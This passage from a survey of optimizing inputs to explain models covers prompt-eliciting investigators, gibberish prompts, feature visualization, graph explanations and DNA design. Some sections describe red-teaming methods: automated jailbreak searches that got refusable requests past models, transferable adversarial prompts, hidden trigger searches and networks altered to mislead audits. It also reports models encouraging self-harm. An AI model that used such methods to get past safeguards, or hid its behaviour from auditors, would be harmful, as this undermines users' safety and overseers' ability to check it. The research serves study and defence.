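where p^(i−1) is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and a "repeat after me" prompt has log p_m = −1 and log p^(i−1) = −10. Its reward is −1 + 5 = 4. A new kind of prompt with values of −4 and −30 gets −4 + 15 = 11, so the new round favours it although it is less effective. One later round learned to begin with a table of facts about the topic, and another learned to write text that leads naturally into y.

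Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 texts that the target had generated as continuations of web passages. The scores in the table are log probabilities of the desired text, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| With DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
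| Average of four Frank-Wolfe rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator's prompts are worse on average than those from DPO alone, but its best prompt is better than DPO's best. Variety helps because different texts need different strategies, and only one prompt has to work.

### Eliciting false answers

For behaviours with no fixed wording, Li and colleagues use a rubric, which is a question that a judge model answers about the target's response. One investigator writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and another writes a prompt to elicit that response. In an early test, optimizing the prompt directly for the judge's score did no better than training on reversed pairs alone.

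They used this approach to look for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. They derived 3,600 rubrics from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each rubric was a test of whether a response supported a particular wrong answer. The investigator wrote 25 prompts per rubric and succeeded if at least one prompt produced such a response.

| Investigator | Success rate |
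|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | 81.7% |
| With DPO | 83.7% |
| Average of all Frank-Wolfe rounds | 85.2% |

Most of the success was therefore already there after training on reversed pairs. Combining the prompts from three Frank-Wolfe rounds raised the rate to 93%, but this gave the investigators 75 attempts per rubric instead of 25. Without a comparison to 75 attempts from the DPO investigator alone, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from variety.

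Some of the examples are convincing. One prompt, meant to elicit the claim that red angers bulls, asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the target replied that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull to charge. Other examples are much weaker. The prompt for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires was a first-person horror story, which the target continued. This counted as a hallucination, although continuing a story is not asserting something false.

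Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both the target and the judge in this experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts in their results exploited weaknesses in the judges, so the percentages depend partly on how strict the judge was.

### A lower bound for rare behaviours

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, the judge scores nearly every prompt zero, so the investigator gets no training signal. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) to get around this problem.

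The trick is to sample the response from a proposal model q that shows the behaviour more readily than the target, then correct for how unlikely the target would be to write it. As set out in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), a prompt x and a sampled response y earn the reward

λS(x, y) + log p_M(y | x) − log q(y | x),

where S is the judge's score and p_M is the target's probability for the response. Averaged over responses from q, the reward can never exceed

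log E[exp(λS(x, y))],

where this average is over the target's own responses. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Raising the reward therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour.

Suppose that only one response shows the behaviour, with S = 1, that q always produces it, and that λ = 10. If the target produces it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reward is 10 − 9.2 = 0.8. A prompt that raises this probability to 1 in 1,000 gets a reward of 10 − 6.9 = 3.1. If the investigator instead sampled 25 responses from the target, the behaviour would appear at least once only 0.25% of the time for the first prompt and 2.5% for the second, so the investigator usually couldn't tell the prompts apart.

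A low reward is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be rare or q may express it in words that the target would never use. A later version of the reward therefore also scores a response sampled from the target. It takes the higher of the values for q's response and the target's, then subtracts log 2. The target's responses become useful once the investigator starts to find prompts that elicit the behaviour.

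Transluce applied the method to open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators found that models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann's talk about the lab's work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes one such prompt, in which an anxious and depressed user asked Qwen for help. Schwettmann adds that these searches don't show how likely such situations are in real use. Measuring that requires real conversations or realistic simulations of users.

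*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open-weight models. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers don't yet know why. They used a white-box search that gradually changes prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generates and tests many prompts. They then sampled many more responses for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all.

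The searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions, especially when a behaviour was hard to elicit. For example, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on one's skin as an instance of the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts that the search found, then revised the instructions wherever the judge disagreed with the labels. They repeated this until the judge consistently matched the human labels.

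### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

Diffusion language models can write a prompt for a given response without special training. They start from masked or random tokens and fill in the whole text over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) restores the given response after every step, so the model fills in a prompt that would plausibly come before it. The method needs access to the target model only to test the finished prompts.

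They used this to attack chat models, but their formula for the chance of success applies to any generator. If a single sampled prompt works with probability α, at least one of N independent samples works with probability

1 − (1 − α)^N.

With α = 1%, 100 samples succeed 63% of the time. With α = one in a million, they succeed 0.01% of the time.

Lüdke and colleagues expect α to be reasonably high because the generator and the target were trained on similar data and so learned largely the same relationship between prompts and responses. This would also explain why the same prompts work on many different models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that prompts from a diffusion model transferred to other models much better than GCG's did, and uses such prompts to train models to resist attacks. Good transfer is a drawback for explaining one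 particular model, though, because a prompt that works on every model mostly reveals something about the data they share. The generator may also be unable to produce prompts that elicit a behaviour only one model has learned.

### What a generator cannot reach

The main objection to all these methods is that they find only inputs the generator can produce. If α in the formula is practically zero, no number of samples helps.

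Generators can do more than repeat their training examples. The image generator of Nguyen and colleagues was trained mostly on pictures of objects, but it produced recognizable ballrooms and jail cells for a classifier of places. Language models can also combine familiar elements in new ways.

Li and colleagues respond to the objection by training for variety. Once an investigator has found one strategy, the Frank-Wolfe reward makes other strategies relatively more rewarding, which can raise α for behaviours that the first strategy misses. On web text, the best of several attempts scores better with this training, which supports their response.

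But DPO learns only from prompts that the investigator has written, so it cannot reinforce a kind of prompt that the investigator never writes, whatever the reward. Each Frank-Wolfe round also restarts from the investigator trained on reversed pairs, which limits how far the rounds can move from that starting point. Li and colleagues did not test whether later rounds can reach a prompt that this starting investigator would almost never write.

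Another of their experiments shows how much the starting point can matter. They trained investigators to make models comply with requests the models should refuse, starting from either real user conversations, which may include attacks written by people, or purely synthetic ones. Both versions succeeded on all 50 test requests against the model used in their training. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which neither had trained on, prompts from the version that started from real conversations worked for 26% of the requests, while prompts from the synthetic version worked for none.

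The posterior itself limits sampling methods. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that always appears when a 12-token prompt contains three particular random tokens. Based on the cross-entropies in the table above, such a prompt has log p(x) = −72.9, compared with −44.4 for an ordinary question. An ordinary question that produced the behaviour once in a trillion attempts would still have a higher posterior probability. A search for such triggers therefore needs to give the prior very little weight, even if this makes many of the prompts it finds unreadable.

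## What unreadable optimized prompts show about a model

Some optimized prompts look like noise but reliably produce a particular output. Any such prompt shows that the model can produce that output, but explaining the model's behaviour takes more. A good explanation lets us predict how the model will respond to new inputs, identifies what in the input causes the response, and holds for the inputs the model normally receives.

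### Gibberish that works like an ordinary prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish with the same effect as a given prompt p*. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B answer p* 100 times, then used GCG to search for the prompt p that makes those answers d₁, …, d₁₀₀ most likely:

p = arg max Σ log P(dᵢ | p).

This also minimizes an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers to the two prompts,

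D(p*‖p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average is over answers to p*. The first term does not depend on p, so the search can ignore it. The divergence is zero only if every answer is equally likely after both prompts. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same 100 answers and suggested a prompt that could have produced them.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | Divergence | GCG's prompt | Divergence |
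|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundcules … cation of stars efect | 4.4 |

By the formula, a divergence of 3.7 means that the original prompt's answers are typically about 40 times less likely after the gibberish, a small drop for a whole answer. After GPT-4's suggestion they are about 270 million times less likely, probably because the suggestion drops the request for exactly two ways and mentions a garden. The gibberish is less random than it looks, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

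The search depended on a good starting point. GCG found a closer match than GPT-4's suggestion for 92% of 100 prompts when it started from that suggestion, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 gibberish prompts to 14 models, and GPT-4 graded whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top grade on 75 prompts, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. This test is looser than measuring the divergence, since a model can get the top grade by guessing what a garbled question means. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

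In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model write a given sentence exactly. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful texts. Vicuna-7B reproduced 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and Llama-2-7B reproduced 40%. Across all four sources, Vicuna-7B reproduced 91% of targets of up to ten tokens but less than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens.

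The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", although the sentences never did, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". These strings evidently appeared because mentioning a source makes the model more likely to produce text from that source. A person can therefore learn something about the model from prompts that are otherwise unreadable.

Cherepanova and Zou also tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts made it write 36% of 60 target sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string of tokens. This suggests that a 20-token prompt can't encode just any text, and that the retrained model still had some of the knowledge rather than getting it all from the prompts. A model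 that had never seen the books would have been a better control.

### Which tokens cause the output

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined which tokens mattered in gibberish prompts. The study covered six models from the Pythia and OLMo families and gave the most detail on 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt made the model write a specific continuation. For example, the prompt that produced "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune", "antibodies" and some fragments, and ended in "they".

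The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Deleting the last token almost always changed the output, and that token usually led naturally into the output, as "they" does here. The pairs formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the output were about as common in the Pile as pairs in ordinary text, whereas most pairs inside the prompts never occurred there.

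Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. An explanation should make such changes predictable, but the link between a token's meaning and the output was usually much weaker. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at replacements that changed a single word of the output. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

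People could also pick out the important tokens to some extent. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the rest. The four people who marked them were the study's own authors, and they could see the output. So the prompts make some sense to people who already know the output, but predicting the output from the prompt alone would be much harder.

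Other tests suggest that nearly every token matters. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown token generally changed the output more for gibberish prompts than for ordinary ones. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of their gibberish prompts, and removing all punctuation broke 97% of those for the Llama models.

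These results are compatible with some tokens being fillers. If about two tokens in ten are dispensable, deleting one at random should fail about 80% of the time. A token with 15 working substitutes out of 10,000 isn't unique, but replacing it at random will almost always fail.

Ordinary text had similar properties. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in prompts taken from Wikipedia without changing what Pythia-6.9B wrote next, and again the last token mattered most. They conclude that gibberish works because of how language models process text in general. If so, researchers can learn something about a model's ordinary behaviour from a gibberish prompt, but only after deleting and replacing its tokens to find out which ones matter.

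Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that models pick keywords out of noise in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of each passage, inserted exclamation marks, and used a version of GCG to change tokens until two models could reconstruct the original. Then they asked five other models questions about the passages.

| Version of the passage | Questions about invented entities | Simple maths problems |
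|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized gibberish | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The optimization clearly helps, but the shuffled words alone are enough to get many of the answers. The gibberish keeps many of the original words, and Duan and colleagues report that results were much worse when they excluded those words from the search. So the models seem to be processing badly scrambled language rather than a secret language. This probably explains why the 2023 prompts worked on so many models, since they all interpret words like "aerate soil" the same way.

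### The same output can come from different processing

A model could process two prompts differently even if its outputs for them matched perfectly. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared gibberish prompts with the ordinary prompts they imitate in 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens to make the gibberish easier to read.

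For the story model, the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." was matched by a gibberish prompt that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended in "dancers." Removing the final full stop from the gibberish made the outputs diverge by 16.23, while removing the next most important token, "Bee", made them diverge by only 2.75. The full stop also mattered most in the original sentence (14.80), but "Tom" came second with 7.65. The two prompts seem to have in common mainly that a sentence has just ended, so we can learn little from the match about how the model uses "Tom".

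A simple classifier could also tell gibberish from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, using only a few of a model's activations at the last token. Applying each model's output layer to the activations of every earlier layer gives a prediction of the next token at each layer. In models trained for chat, the predictions for the gibberish and ordinary prompts were similar in the early layers, grew apart in the middle ones, and came together sharply in the last few. In models without chat training, the predictions tended to differ more from the start.

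Studying a gibberish prompt could therefore give a wrong idea of how the model handles the ordinary one. But the evidence that the two use separate mechanisms is limited. In most layers, setting the most distinctive activations to zero damaged the ordinary prompts about as much as the gibberish ones. The predictions from earlier layers are also rough, because the output layer was trained only on the last layer's activations.

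Readable prompts can be just as puzzling as unreadable ones. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for fluent instructions about tone, ritual or persona that had nothing to do with the task but still improved a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts from an optimizer that was allowed to describe the task. On a set of hard science questions, gibberish with a few English words to set the answer format did as well as the fluent prompts (55.2% against 54.4%). But when the aim was to make the model always choose option A, the fluent prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and the gibberish 56.7%.

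Nobody can tell from these fluent prompts why they work. They may work partly by changing how the model presents its answers. With standard prompts, the same model scored a surprisingly low 47% to 83% on school maths problems, possibly because the scoring program didn't recognize the form of some correct answers.

The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the school maths problems with a prompt optimized for them but only 14.2% with one optimized for medical questions. Unlike the 2023 gibberish, these prompts could not contain words from the task, because a filter removed any that did.

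A string can also produce strange behaviour without having a hidden meaning. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how models responded to short strings of mixed scripts that contained no clear request. The models often wrote that the string was unreadable and that they should stop or ask for clarification, but then kept going. Some invented a task, and others repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. The likely cause is the lack of a readable request, so analysing the string token by token would probably explain very little. The examples were chosen to illustrate these patterns, so they don't show how common the patterns are.

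### Can people predict the response to a new input?

Researchers have tested this directly for images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a feature map in GoogLeNet. A feature map is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The images shown were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the feature map more.

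In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

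One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour, but the test can't show whether synthetic images are better at revealing unusual triggers. The test was also fairly easy, because one of the two test photographs activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly. No participant saw synthetic images and photographs together, which is how Olah and colleagues recommend using them.

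Another defence of synthetic images is that they help people understand what causes a unit to activate, because the optimizer leaves out irrelevant background. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and had to say which patch changed a unit's activation more. Synthetic images helped somewhat, but no more than natural ones did.

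These studies are several years old and cover only one visualization method, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues' comparison of real and generated passages suggests a similar conclusion for text.

### When the strongest inputs mislead

An optimized input can also be a poor guide to how a model handles typical inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues gave an extreme example in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They altered image networks so that feature visualization produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the units did on natural images, while the networks' ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same. This works because a network can process synthetic images through a different route from natural ones.

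Someone has to build such a network on purpose, and most developers have no reason to, so the result is most relevant to audits of models whose makers may want to hide something. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones, much as language models process gibberish differently from ordinary text.

Even without any manipulation, optimization can give a misleading picture of a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on lines of French poetry and 7 on knitting patterns, and knitting patterns are a thousand times more common in the text the model reads. A perfect optimizer will return French poetry, or perhaps a mixture of the two if that scores higher. This result is the correct maximum, but it misses nearly everything the neuron does in practice. Repeating the search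 may not help, because every successful run can end in French poetry. Requiring the results to differ from one another, as Olah and colleagues did with images, makes knitting patterns more likely to appear.

Real examples can mislead in a related way. The BERT neuron whose top sentences were about songs, dates or pockets, depending on the collection, was part of a larger experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they were chosen. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences furthest along a random direction in BERT's activations, or random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets.

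A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron stands for a concept, because random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for concepts, produce clear patterns too. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along a direction can therefore resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent what they share, and a different collection will give a different pattern. People also tend to see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators differed a lot in how many they found.

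Some neurons do track the same thing in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common tokens appeared in sentences across the whole range of activations, instead of only in the top ten. For about 1.6% of token-neuron pairs, the token became steadily more frequent in all four collections as activation rose, or steadily less frequent in all four. This is far more than chance would produce.

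People can imagine patterns in optimized inputs too. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, and the same check works for optimized prompts. If a prompt suggests that a neuron detects phrases like "for example", ordinary texts with such phrases should activate it more than similar texts without them, whether they come from novels, news or computer code.

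## Graphs, molecules and genetic sequences

When inputs have to obey rules, as molecules do, the search has to follow those rules too, or it may return something that cannot exist. For example, no ordinary molecule contains a carbon atom with six bonds. Text prompts are less constrained, since a person could type even gibberish.

Many models of molecules take as input a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) receives the type of each node and an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours. An edge either exists or doesn't, so gradient ascent has the same problem as with tokens. The bonds in a molecule must also match each atom's valence, the number of bonds it can form, which is four for carbon and two for oxygen.

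### Growing a graph one edge at a time

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, trained a policy, a second network that chooses what to do next, to build graphs that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. The policy starts with a single atom. At each step, it picks a node and joins it either to another node in the graph or to a new atom. If the classifier has ℓ classes and gives the graph G a probability p(G) of belonging to the chosen one, the reward for the step is

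R = p(G) − 1/ℓ + λ₁ · average[p(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ · (rule penalty).

The average covers ten finished graphs G′ that the policy builds from G. It helps with patterns that take several steps to build. A ring needs at least three edges, and the first two form only a chain, but they can still earn a reward if the finished graphs often contain rings. For molecules, a step that breaks a rule such as valence gets a total reward of −1. XGNN undoes every step with a negative reward, so illegal bonds never stay in the graph.

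Yuan and colleagues applied this method to a classifier trained on MUTAG, a collection of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms), both of which chemists associate with mutations. The graphs for the non-mutagenic class often contained chlorine. But when Yuan and colleagues varied the starting atom, the policy also produced chlorine-containing graphs that the classifier labelled mutagenic.

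The NO₂ groups are the most convincing of these findings. Wang and Shen (2022) point out in *GNNInterpreter* that carbon rings are common in both classes, so the rings may do little to distinguish the classes. Chlorine may be just as uninformative. When Wang and Shen gave random graphs to their own MUTAG classifier, it assigned the non-mutagenic class an average probability of 93%. If that class is the default, almost any graph without NO₂ will score highly for it, so there is no particular pattern for the search to find.

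### Giving each edge a probability

GNNInterpreter does without a policy. It gives each possible edge an adjustable number ω, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. To sample an edge, it draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and computes

a = sigmoid((ω + log ε − log(1 − ε))/τ).

This is the Gumbel-softmax trick for a choice between two options. With ω = 0 and ε = 0.7, the edge has a value of 0.70 at temperature τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1, which is almost a real edge. The formula is smooth, so the gradient can reach ω. Atom types get probabilities in a similar way.

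Wang and Shen wanted to avoid writing chemical rules by hand, so they maximize

f(G) + μ cos(h(G), h̄),

where f(G) is the logit of the chosen class, h(G) is the GNN's internal summary of the graph, h̄ is the average summary of the training graphs in that class, and cos is the cosine similarity. The second term favours graphs that resemble the training data, although it doesn't guarantee correct valences. Without it, the search reached a much higher logit for the mutagenic class, but the graphs contained no NO₂ at all. Images optimized without a regularizer fail in the same way.

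With both terms, the mutagenic graph contained five NO₂ groups, while XGNN's contained one. Wang and Shen consider five groups the better explanation because compounds with more NO₂ are more likely to cause mutations. The search took 12 seconds, compared with 128 for XGNN, and the classifier gave its graphs an average probability of 1.000, compared with 0.986 for XGNN's. But both methods maximize this probability, so it measures how well the search succeeded, not how much a person learns from the graph.

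Wang and Shen also tried XGNN on a collection of graphs with and without rings. Yuan and colleagues had reported clear results on this collection, but in Wang and Shen's test XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes. Wang and Shen had to train their own classifier because part of the original code was missing, which may explain the difference.

Wang and Shen's best evidence comes from a classifier that recognizes small patterns of coloured nodes with 99.6% accuracy. The optimized graph for one pattern, House-X, didn't match the real pattern, yet the classifier labelled it House-X with certainty. They guessed that the classifier relied only on how many neighbours of certain colours each node had. To test this, they designed eight wrong patterns that met the same condition and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X,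 depending on the pattern. The optimized graph had helped them correctly predict errors on new inputs that the classifier's high accuracy gave no reason to expect.

More recent methods generate many graphs and then choose among them. *GIN-Graph* (2025) trains a generator and uses rules and a score to select valid explanations. *GCFX* (2026) generates counterfactuals, which are graphs that are similar to real ones but that the model classifies differently. It then selects a small, varied set that covers as many of the real graphs as possible.

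### Building valence into the input

It is also possible to represent molecules in a way that rules out most illegal ones from the start. Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024), in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, store one adjustable number for each pair of atoms, square it, and round it to get the bond order, which is 0 for no bond, 1 for a single bond and 2 for a double bond. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they use

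r(x) = [x] + a(x − [x]),

where [x] is the nearest whole number and a is a small slope. With a = 0.1, for example, 1.4 becomes 1.04. This is close to a single bond but still increases slightly with x, so there is a gradient to follow.

The bonds then determine each atom's element. A node is carbon if its bond orders add up to four, nitrogen if they add up to three, and oxygen if they add up to two. An atom therefore can't have the wrong number of bonds for its element, and the search only has to keep the totals from exceeding four.

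Therrien and colleagues trained a GNN to predict a molecule's energy gap, which affects the colour of light it can emit, and generated 100 molecules for each of three target gaps. The search for each molecule continued until the GNN's predicted gap was within 0.01 electronvolts (eV) of the target. They then calculated the gaps with density functional theory, a much slower method based on physics. The GNN's average error was about 0.8 eV on the generated molecules, compared with 0.12 eV on ordinary test molecules. Even so, 130 of the 300 molecules had calculated gaps within 0.5 eV of their targets, slightly more than the 119 from a genetic algorithm that used the same GNN.

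Many of the molecules with the largest errors contained a bond between two oxygen atoms. For one group of molecules, the GNN predicted gaps of around 9.3 eV, but the calculated gaps were around 8 eV. These molecules all obeyed the valence rules, so enforcing those rules did not prevent the search from exploiting the GNN's errors. Therrien and colleagues suggest retraining the GNN on such molecules, which would make the search a way to find and repair the GNN's weaknesses.

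Rules can also determine which sequences a search considers. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions for making a protein, and many different mRNAs can encode the same protein. *Sampling-based Continuous Optimization for Messenger RNA Design* (2026) restricts its search to a lattice in which each path is an mRNA for a fixed protein. It samples complete paths and adjusts the probability of each choice along them.

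### Four letters at each position

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a model might predict how strongly a protein binds to a given stretch of it. Killoran and colleagues (2017), in *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models*, applied the softmax method used for text to DNA, with four adjustable numbers at each position instead of one for every token in a vocabulary. They also put a trained generator in front of the predictor and optimized the generator's input code, as Nguyen and colleagues had done with images.

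*Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design* (Linder and Seelig, 2021) identifies two problems with the softmax approach. First, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a letter that has become very likely is slow to change. Second, predictors are trained only on real sequences and may respond strangely to blends of letters.

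Their method, Fast SeqProp, draws an actual letter at every position and runs the predictor on the resulting sequence. A random draw has no gradient, so the backward pass treats the drawn letters as if they were the probabilities. This is called a straight-through gradient. If g_k is the gradient of the score with respect to letter k at some position, the number behind letter j changes in proportion to

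p_j (g_j − Σ_k p_k g_k).

Suppose that the draw at one position is A and the values are as follows.

| Letter | Probability | Gradient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| G | 0.1 | 3 | +0.2 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

G becomes more likely, although the predictor has not yet evaluated a sequence with G there. If the gradient was wrong about G, later draws that contain G can correct the error. PEZ uses the same idea for prompts.

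Fast SeqProp also rescales the adjustable numbers at every step to stop them from growing too large. A learned scale controls how random the draws are, so they vary widely at first and less later. On three of five predictors, Fast SeqProp scored at least as high after 200 updates as earlier gradient methods did after 20,000.

Biologists already knew many of the patterns that these predictors should learn, so they could check the results. When Linder and Seelig maximized the predicted binding of the protein SPI1, the resulting sequence contained several copies of the pattern SPI1 is known to bind. With a predictor for another protein, CTCF, the optimized sequence contained four CTCF binding sites.

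Searching over DNA's four letters is easier than searching over tens of thousands of tokens because there are far fewer changes to try. A sequence of 200 letters has only 600 possible single-letter changes, and even its 179,100 possible double changes are few enough to test. If all four letters start out equally likely, random draws also try each of them at every position within a few steps, whereas a search over 50,000 tokens would never try most of them. The search is easier even though there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ DNA sequences of 200 letters, far more than there are prompts of twelve tokens.

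Unusual strings are also less of a problem for some DNA models. Optimus 5-Prime, which predicts how efficiently cells translate an mRNA into protein, was trained on 280,000 random sequences, so a random-looking string is normal input for it.

Researchers use similar methods to design proteins, which have an alphabet of 20 amino acids. To design proteins that switch between states, *SwitchCraft* (2026) gives a structure predictor a mixture of raw numbers, probabilities and actual amino acids, then shifts the mixture towards the actual amino acids over 240 steps. *TorchCraft* (2026), which designs proteins that bind to a target, also ends with straight-through steps on real sequences.

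### Checking optimized sequences in the laboratory

An optimized DNA sequence reveals something about the model, as an optimized prompt does, but it also comes with a prediction about cells that biologists can test by making the molecule and measuring its effects.

In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Malinois on 776,474 DNA sequences whose effect on gene activity had been measured in three types of human cell. They then used Fast SeqProp and two gradient-free methods to look for sequences that would switch on a gene in only one type. They scored each sequence by its predicted activity in that type minus the higher of its predicted activities in the other two. They then measured tens of thousands of optimized and natural sequences in the laboratory and counted how many were specific to the intended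 type.

| Sequences | Specific | Specific by a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| Natural, chosen by Malinois | 73.6% | 21.5% |
| Natural, chosen by biochemical markers | 40.6% | 4.7% |

The natural sequences chosen by Malinois are the equivalent of dataset examples, since they are the best ones found in a scan of the human genome. The optimized sequences did better than these in real cells as well as in the model's predictions. Across all tested sequences, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.79 to 0.91, about the same as for natural sequences held out from training (0.88 to 0.89), so the search evidently did not rely much on errors in Malinois.

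Optimization exploited an error in Optimus 5-Prime. Linder and Seelig found that sequences optimized for the original version became overly rich in T. *Optimizing 5'UTRs for mRNA-delivered gene editing using deep learning* (Castillo-Hair, Fedak and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier designs with long runs of U, the RNA counterpart of T, had performed worse than predicted in the laboratory. Researchers retrained the model on these measurements, and it then correctly predicted that such sequences reduce translation. The original version probably made this mistake because long runs are so rare in random sequences. A given stretch of 20 letters is all T in about one in a trillion of them. The optimized sequences still explained the original model correctly, even though the laboratory measurements showed that the model was wrong about cells.

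A sequence can also fail because the score measures the wrong thing. Castillo-Hair and colleagues optimized the start of an mRNA for ribosome load, the number of protein-building ribosomes attached to it. The mRNA encoded a gene-editing enzyme, and 24 of 29 designs led to high editing efficiency. Some of the other five had a high measured ribosome load, but their mRNA broke down sooner and many copies carried no ribosomes.

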